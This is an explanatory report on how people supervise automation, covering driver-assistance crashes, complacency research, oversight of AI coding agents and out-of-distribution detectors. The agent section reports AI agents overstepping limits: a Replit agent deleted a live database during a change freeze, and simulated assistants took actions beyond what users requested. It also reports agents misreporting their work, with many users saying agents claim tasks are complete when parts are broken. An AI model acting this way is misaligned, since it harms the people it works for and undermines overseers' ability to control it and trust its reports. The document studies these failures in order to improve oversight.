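Drivers supervising automation also tend to respond later than people driving by hand. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and left less time before a potential collision than manual drivers, most of whom responded proactively to the hazards.

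Bainbridge warned that operators' skills gradually deteriorate without practice, while operators usually take over in abnormal conditions that demand more skill than normal running. Some skills may fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their manual control and instrument scanning mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If driving is similar, an operator might still steer well but struggle to work out what has gone wrong.

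### Do more automated systems fail harder?

The degree of automation (DOA) rises as software takes over more of a task, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves routine performance but makes people perform worse when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence, a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014 and that covered 18 experiments.

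In the meta-analysis, more automation tended to go with better routine performance but worse performance after the automation broke down. The average rank correlation between automation and performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments for routine performance, and −0.34 across nine experiments for performance after a breakdown. The scale runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that every increase in automation goes with better performance. People also tended to lose track of the current situation as automation increased.

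The trade-off was steepest when software moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that included this shift, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although not all six measured it. The correlations are based on ranks, which show only the direction of an effect, so we can't use them to estimate how many more failures people would miss. Most of the 18 experiments also used students as participants.

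*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenged this trade-off by testing licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation improved the crews' situational awareness and did not measurably worsen their handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning had previously argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

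Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, so it is unsurprising that the software didn't make the failure harder to manage. They also objected that the awareness questions were about which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal an effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved when more was automated. The reply doesn't settle how large the effect is among experts in real jobs.

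*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), an air traffic control experiment, suggests that a simpler aid, highlighting aircraft that might conflict, can help people catch mistakes by more advanced automation. But people were worse at catching those mistakes when the highlighting also failed. An unfamiliar condition could make both aids fail together if they depend on the same sensors.

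### Monitoring the driver

A driver-monitoring system typically uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes, and sounds an alert if they look away for too long. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed one that also sent reports to supervisors. The operator's last long glance away from the road began six seconds before impact. If such a system had alerted her after three seconds, she would have had about one second after the alert to start braking fully, by the NTSB's figures. But seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and an alert for each one would have given a supervisor some chance to intervene before the emergency.

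Simpler systems check only for hands on the wheel, and drivers can learn to satisfy them without paying attention. In a study reported by Malay Mail (2024), 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot received 3,858 attention warnings over 19,300 kilometres, or about one every 5 kilometres. The drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Many quickly learned the timing of the reminders, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary from IIHS, the US road-safety institute that ran the study. In a separate month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using the system than when driving unassisted, and for some this tendency grew over time.

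Camera monitoring is harder to defeat with a nudge of the steering wheel, but it has not prevented serious crashes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera monitors their attention. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Three people died, and neither driver tried to brake, according to CBT News. The NTSB found that Ford's monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction and that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

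Alcohol contributed to the Philadelphia crash; the NTSB found that the driver was impaired. A camera that checks only where a driver is looking may not detect that they are too drunk to respond. The same type of hazard has appeared in other systems, including openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. NHTSA began investigating openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

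These crashes show that supervision can fail, but they don't show that the cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones. Ford says drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). At the average US death rate per mile in 2013, there would be about 11 deaths over that distance. But the three deaths above come only from crashes the NTSB chose to investigate, and highways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. A fair comparison would need a full count of BlueCruise deaths and the death rate for highways.

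Studies have disagreed about how partial automation affects drivers' workload and where they look, which is why Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Drivers may switch the system on when they already plan to do something else, which would make automation look more distracting than it is. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety is examining this possibility with data from more than 230 drivers, comparing periods when the system was on with periods when it was available but off.

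Driver monitoring can help with unforeseen failures because it can direct a driver's eyes to the road whatever the software is about to get wrong. But the reminders used by Victor and colleagues also directed drivers' eyes to the road, and more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

### Returning manual control at intervals

Another approach is to hand the task back to the operator from time to time, to renew both attention and skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiments. Partway through, participants took over the monitored task for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. They then caught significantly more of its failures than people whose automation had run without a break.

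Some cars also share control continuously, letting the driver make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off. In a survey in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would drive with their hands off the wheel. The survey measured what people said they would do, and drivers who prefer to stay involved may choose those cars in the first place.

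Having a person drive some of the time to stay alert can itself cause crashes. Suppose software crashes a tenth as often as a person in routine conditions. If the person drives 10% of the time, the crash rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the rate with the software driving throughout. The extra alertness would have to prevent at least as many crashes as the manual driving adds. Practice in a simulator or manual control of a task where mistakes do little harm avoids this added risk.

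Taking manual control periodically should help operators handle unforeseen failures that call for ordinary skills, such as braking and steering. It helps less with understanding a strange situation, because operators practise mostly in familiar ones.

### Inserting test failures

Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, then tell screeners whether they spotted the weapon. This is meant to make targets less rare, so that screeners expect to find something and stay ready to report it. The signal detection model from the previous section shows how this could work. For an observer with a sensitivity of 3 who minimises total errors, raising the share of problem cases from 1% to 10% cuts the share missed from about 51% to 22%. False alarms rise from about 0.1% of normal cases to 1.3%.

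Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that brief retraining sessions, with common targets and feedback on every answer, helped people keep a better threshold for reporting targets when they went back to searching for rare ones without feedback. Several other attempts to shift the threshold had failed.

A company can't safely stage failures in front of a car on a public road, but it could test remote staff, such as the agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin. Supervisors could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' normal queue, as long as the agents' responses to those scenes never reached a moving car. Supervisors would learn how often agents made such mistakes, and the agents would have a reason to look carefully.

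The benefit may not extend to failures that nobody thought to insert. Wolfe and colleagues retrained people on the kinds of target they would later search for. In the luggage game described earlier, regular practice with common illegal items did not make players good at finding the rarest ones. Varied tests might encourage operators to check more broadly, but operators could also learn to recognise the tests.

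### Training and warnings

Simulator training can show operators failures they would almost never meet at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to failures of an automated diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail, but they still did not check it completely.

Training can't help an operator who isn't looking. Uber's operator had completed a three-week course and told investigators that she routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while supervising the cars, so she probably knew how to respond to one.

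Telling operators about known weaknesses takes fewer resources, but the evidence that it works is poor. Instructions did not prevent the crashes in Victor and colleagues' track experiment, and in one of Song and Wolfe's hazard experiments, a warning about the rarity effect did not reduce it. Macnamara (2026) argues that relying on AI may change people's attention and decisions without their awareness. If so, operators may not notice when they need to act on what they were told.

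A list of weaknesses also covers only those engineers have already found. Training could include failures that trainees haven't been told about and reward trainees for stopping when they can't explain what the system is doing. This might prepare them better for new kinds of failure, but only a test on failures left out of the training could show whether it does.

### Better supervision or no human backup?

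Researchers have long disagreed about what to ask of drivers of automated cars. *Engaging with highly automated driving* (Louw, Merat and Jamson, 2014) describes one camp that wants designs to keep drivers engaged and another that says drivers should not have to monitor the road continuously.

One argument for better supervision is that current supervision is often poor. In Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have had time to act, and Uber had neglected obvious precautions. It later put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) called for standardised performance requirements and greater oversight of partial automation. A person can also respond to hazards that no engineer anticipated, and most drivers in the test-track experiments avoided the object.

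People who want to stop relying on a human can point to the drivers in the same experiments who crashed despite reminders and instructions. Real supervisors must also stay ready for far longer than 30 minutes. Victor and colleagues concluded that engineers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must stay actively in control.

The Tempe crash also offers evidence for an automatic backup. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations of 20 variations in the woman's movements, the Volvo system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together.

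A car can have both a human operator and emergency braking as backups. If the operator misses half of all dangerous failures and emergency braking misses 15%, only 7.5% get past both, provided their misses are independent. In unfamiliar conditions, they may not be. Heavy rain might hide a stopped car from both the driver and the sensors, and emergency braking built for cars and pedestrians may not respond to deep water.

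Removing the human backup therefore makes sense only if the car can recognise trouble and reach a safe state by itself. The Waymo car in San Antonio recognised the trouble but did not reach a safe state, and nobody was on board to brake.

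## Do people supervising AI software agents miss failures in the same way?

Someone supervising a car may have only a second or two to prevent a crash. A programmer supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands to complete a task, can often spend an hour checking the result before anyone uses it. But the programmer has far more to check, and a mistake may be harder to see than floodwater around a car's wheels.

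### What supervising an agent involves

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervised agents. Before handing over a task, many developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must not delete. They also agreed on a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. They could watch the agent's log and interrupt the agent, but rarely watched closely. They talked most about reviewing the finished code.

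Many took shortcuts in that review. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. These shortcuts save time when the agent has done the work properly, but reviewers who rely on them can miss a failure that the tests don't catch and the summary doesn't mention.

The amount of code that agents produce encourages reviewers to take shortcuts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' output. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

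Reviewers' extra time doesn't help if the agent can do lasting damage before they look. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this case among 695 incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between check-ins, and not only on the underlying model.

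### Approving actions one at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or open a sensitive file. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code later may not reveal the harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

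Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. However, the survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits and can't show what caused them.

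Approval prompts often give people little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative; a request to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script will do.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether asking users for approval less often would help. The 113 participants had no software background and supervised 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. A second group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money and deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.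 A third group left the decisions to an AI model.

The group with rules saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for the group that judged every action, but the share of excessive actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. The group had set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", and people personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Excessive actions made up nearly two fifths of the total, so rarity can't explain these approvals. Some participants may have wanted the extra actions, so some approvals may not have been missed failures.

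### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch mistakes in an agent's finished work. In the study, 36 people aged 19 to 35, most with intermediate Python skills, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The code had to pass automatic checks, and participants were warned that these covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

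The agent wrote correct code for two of the six tasks. For another two, it wrote code with an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. For the remaining two, its code passed the checks but had a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

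Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

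The researchers traced what happened in each case.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
| Exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

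In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a risk specific to the task. Most of these participants made some extra effort, such as asking the agent to check its own code. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers made a similar mistake when they checked the autopilot against its own GPS receiver. In the classic complacency experiments, people caught nearly all failures when monitoring was their only task. The participants in this study also had no competing task but still missed most of the silent defects, so paying attention was not enough to catch them.

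The order of the tasks seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. An obvious failure may make people check more carefully, and a single success may be enough to make them relax again. This would fit the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing.

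The evidence for this is thin, because the 11 cases came from only six people, and two more successes would have tripled the rate. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after them in the same round of three tasks. But half of the cases where it came after were from the second round, and by then everyone had seen a visible failure in the first, so this comparison can't show how people behave before they have seen one.

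Participants also fixed more of the silent defects between rounds, rising from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks targeted the task's requirements, and they interpreted the results better. The researchers had shown them how their first three solutions performed, so some learned that they had missed something. They may have learned more from this than from a failure that the software pointed out, though practice could also explain the improvement.

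### Do experienced users check less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

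Checking an agent less often can be sensible if it has become more reliable. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, rather than approving each step. They may catch more serious mistakes with less effort if they have learned which situations need attention. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

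The same figures could also mean that people check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four percentage points, while automatic approval rose by more than 20. Users who approve each step can reject a bad action before it happens. Once they switch approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent instead, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections.

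The interruption rate also isn't a measure of what share of mistakes people catch. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of turns and every interruption stops one. New users would then stop half of the mistakes, and experienced users nine in ten. But if experienced users gave the agent harder tasks and it made mistakes in 30% of their turns, they would stop only three in ten. In practice, many interruptions don't stop a serious mistake. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

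To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many serious mistakes the agent made, including those discovered later, and what share users stopped in time. They would also need to count rejected actions and follow the same people on similar tasks, because people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Inserting harmless mistakes at a known rate, as airports do with images of weapons, would make it easier to measure the share that users catch.

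Other evidence offers some support for the view that people check less. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve actions without close review more often, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how people change with experience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

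Anthropic's data cover only its own product and come from late 2025 and early 2026, when agents were less capable than they are now. The company has a commercial interest in showing that people can supervise its agents safely. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting their settings.

### When an AI's answer helps a person judge

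An AI's help with checking may be least useful to a supervisor when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions on subjects ranging from science to detecting deception. They selected questions on which the AI model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

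People's accuracy on 122 of these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant. The model was wrong on about 62% of the questions, so the smaller gain, if real, accounts for about a third of the overall improvement. The participants were non-experts answering questions rather than supervising an agent.

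In another method, the model split each question into parts and passed the parts it was least sure of to a person, who did not see its overall answer. Xu and colleagues found no similar gap between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. However, this method did not help people detect deception, because the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

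Experts miss many AI mistakes too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly disputed 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, barely more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct AI rating.

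People can still catch things that agents overlook. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors, but other agents may have corrected many of the rest first.

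### Rare failures and unfamiliar tasks

None of these studies shows whether people miss more of an agent's failures as it becomes more reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues gave every participant faulty code in four of six tasks, and Yan kept the share of excessive actions at 7 in 18. Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers but didn't vary how often the model was wrong. Anthropic's users worked with an agent that improved over time, but their tasks also changed.

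Two other studies come closer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varies the AI's errors and the difficulty of the task, but measures people's willingness to use the AI rather than how many errors they catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the rarity effect again, but among people labelling data rather than supervising an agent.

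The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mostly anecdotal. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they trusted agents when they lacked the knowledge to check them. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked legitimate. A task can be new to the developer but routine for the agent, or the reverse. The greatest danger is probably in tasks unfamiliar to both, where the agent is more likely to fail and the developer is less likely to notice.

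Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right if both were trained on similar data, because they may make the same mistakes, as the models in *Humanity's First Exam* often did.

A direct test would give people the same defects at different rates, in both familiar and unfamiliar code. Researchers would need roughly 100 defects in each condition to detect a drop from 60% to 40% in the share caught. If one task in 100 contained a defect, participants would need to review about 10,000 tasks in that condition. At six minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or ten hours for each of 100 people.

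## How can software recognise unfamiliar conditions?

Programmers told to check a coding agent's work still missed most of its silent defects, and some drivers crashed into objects they were looking at. Software can do part of this monitoring. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is while the system runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It can check every camera frame from every car in a fleet, which no team of people could do.

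Engineers usually have to set the threshold using familiar data alone, because they have no examples of conditions nobody has foreseen. They might choose a threshold that only 1% of ordinary frames exceed. The detector is useful only if unfamiliar frames exceed that threshold much more often, which depends on how the detector computes the score.

### How researchers measure detectors

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

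A detector in use has only one threshold, so researchers often also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a high false alarm rate. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier model of an observer looking for rare problems, AUROC determines the other measures.

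| AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 83% |

If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 still misses half of the unfamiliar inputs when engineers accept false alarms on only 1% of the familiar ones. Real scores rarely follow these distributions, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at that false-alarm rate.

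### Confidence in the answer

The detectors that need the least computation use the scores a classifier already produces for each class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper, uses the highest softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen answer. A low value is treated as a sign that the input may be misclassified or unfamiliar. This needs no extra training. But the paper also reports that this probability is misleading on its own as a measure of confidence, and many networks still assign high probabilities to their answers on inputs far from their training data.

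*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses the same class scores, fₖ(x), in a different way. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Suppose a network sorts scenes into "clear road", "vehicle" and "pedestrian". It gives a dry road the scores (10, 0, 0) and a flooded road the scores (4, −6, −6). In both cases "clear road" leads by 10, so its softmax confidence is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 2), or about 0.9999. The energies are about −10 and −4, so a threshold of −7 would flag the flood while softmax confidence could not tell the two scenes apart.

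Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 6 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by 6. In a real example from the 2020 paper, a network trained on other images was shown a house number. Its confidence was 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a familiar image, but the energy was −7.11 for the house number and −11.19 for the familiar image.

Energy can distinguish unfamiliar inputs only if they produce lower class scores overall than familiar ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), ordinary training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. But nothing forces the energy of unfamiliar inputs to stay high. If an input's highest class score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, its energy falls without limit and it looks increasingly familiar.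 Engineers can train the network to keep a gap between the energies of the two groups, but this requires a sample of unfamiliar inputs, which may not resemble the ones the system eventually meets.

A deeper objection applies to both scores. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known class to choose, while a detector must determine whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier may reasonably be uncertain about a familiar scene, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, yet confident about something entirely new. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs can confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two.

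### Distance from the training examples

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses an answer. Distance-based detectors compare a new input's features with those of the training examples. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the features normally vary together. In its basic form, the method has three steps:

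1. Run the training images through the network and calculate the average features, μ_c, of each class c.
2. Calculate a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
3. For a new input with features z, find the distance to the nearest class average:

D(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The input (1, 1) follows the usual pattern, and its squared distance is about 1.05. The input (1, −1) is just as far from the average on each feature but breaks the pattern, and its squared distance is 20. The detector can therefore flag an unusual combination of ordinary values. The 2018 method also adds a small, calculated change to the input and combines distances from several layers of the network.

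The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud. If a class has one cluster of daytime images and another of night-time images, its average may lie in the empty space between them, and the detector will rate an input there as highly familiar. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this assumption. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes, they use the distance from the new input's features to the k-th closest training example. An input in the empty space is far from every example, so it gets a high unfamiliarity score.

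A detector that compares new inputs with training examples must store and search those examples. When researchers at Vanderbilt University compared each new camera image directly with 8,160 training images, the search took about two seconds, but the car received a new image every 50 milliseconds. Comparing features is faster because they are much shorter than images, but the search time still grows with the size of the training set unless engineers use an approximate method.

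Both kinds of distance depend on features that the network learned for another purpose. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it produced similar features for both, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To test how much of the problem came from the choice of distance, they also trained a separate classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. In other cases the information was there, but irrelevant features obscured it. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the Mahalanobis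 detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse on others, so engineers can't choose them without knowing which kind to expect.

### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first, the encoder, compresses an input x into a short code, and the second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the code. Engineers train both on familiar data only, then use the reconstruction error as the score:

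z(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ is the rebuilt input. An autoencoder trained on dry roads should rebuild asphalt well and reflections in deep water badly. The method needs no labels and no access to the driving system's own networks.

It is hard to choose how much the autoencoder should be able to learn. If the code is too short, the autoencoder loses fine detail in familiar images. In the Vanderbilt experiments, one failed to rebuild a speed-limit sign accurately, so an ordinary scene looked unfamiliar until the car had passed the sign. If the networks are too flexible, they may rebuild unfamiliar inputs almost as well as familiar ones, a weakness noted in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On driving images, reconstruction error also tends to be less consistent than distance when the weather changes or someone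 deliberately alters the picture.

A small error spread over many pixels can outweigh a large error in the few that matter. One remedy is to use a saliency map to weight each pixel by its influence on the driving system's output. This reduces alarms about harmless details, but it depends on the driving network responding to what matters. If the flood has little effect on that network's output, the detector may give it little weight.

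### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several models on the same task, each with a different random start or a different sample of the data. They should agree where the training data constrain them and may diverge elsewhere. If M models give the predictions ŷ₁ to ŷ_M, with an average of ȳ, the score is their variance:

z(x) = (1/M) × Σ ‖ŷₘ − ȳ‖².

Suppose three models estimate the distance to a stationary car. On a clear day their estimates are 19, 20 and 21 metres, so the variance is about 0.7. In heavy rain the estimates are 12, 21 and 30 metres, and the variance rises to 54. The average estimate barely changes, so a system that used only the average would get no warning.

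Running an ensemble of M models takes roughly M times as much computation as running one. A bigger problem is that models with similar designs and training data often make the same mistakes, so they may all classify a flood as wet asphalt. Li and colleagues argue that adding models doesn't solve the basic problem, because an ensemble still measures uncertainty about the answer rather than whether the conditions are unfamiliar.

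### Using a pretrained vision model

A detector built on a driving network misses differences that the network does not represent. A vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on a very broad collection of images, may represent differences that the driving network's training did not require it to learn. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors that use such models.

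Their method converts each of the driving system's training images into features, f, using the pretrained model. It then fits a probability density, p(f), to those features and scores a new image by −log p(f), so that images in sparse regions get high scores. One way to fit the density is a Gaussian mixture, which adds together several bell-shaped clouds:

p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ).

Here πₖ is the weight of cloud k, μₖ its centre and Σₖ its covariance. The other main option is a normalising flow, a reversible network g that reshapes the features into a single standard bell curve. The density is then

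p(f) = N(g(f) | 0, I) × |det J(f)|,

where the last factor corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. Neither version needs examples of unfamiliar images or access to the driving network.

Keser and colleagues fitted the densities to Cityscapes, a public collection of city street images. They measured misses with FPR95, a common metric. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed and reported the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, which is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. One of their strongest detectors combined a normalising flow with Grounding DINO, a model pretrained to find objects from text descriptions.

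| Unfamiliar images | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Real road hazards (Lost and Found) | 16% |
| Artificial objects | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Thick artificial fog | 0% |
| Real fog | 8% |
| Real night | 2% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% |

The detector caught nearly all images with artificial rain, which looked like drops on the lens, but missed about a third of those with real rain. A test that relies on artificial weather could therefore make a detector look much better than it is. No pretrained model was best in all conditions. A version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, missed only 22% of the real rain images but 67% of those with light fog.

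On the real road hazards, the Grounding DINO detector reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.68 for nearest neighbours and 0.50 for energy. The older detectors ran inside a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, so these figures don't compare the scoring methods alone. A closer comparison changed only the pretraining and kept the design of the feature network and the density method the same. In that comparison, features from a network trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, reached 0.86. But with a different network design, the ImageNet features detected fog better than the foundation model's features, so broader pretraining doesn't always help.

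An image-level score also can't show whether the detector responded to the hazard on the road or to streets and a camera that differed from those in Cityscapes. If it responded only to the streets and camera, it could miss an unfamiliar object in the lane on a familiar street.

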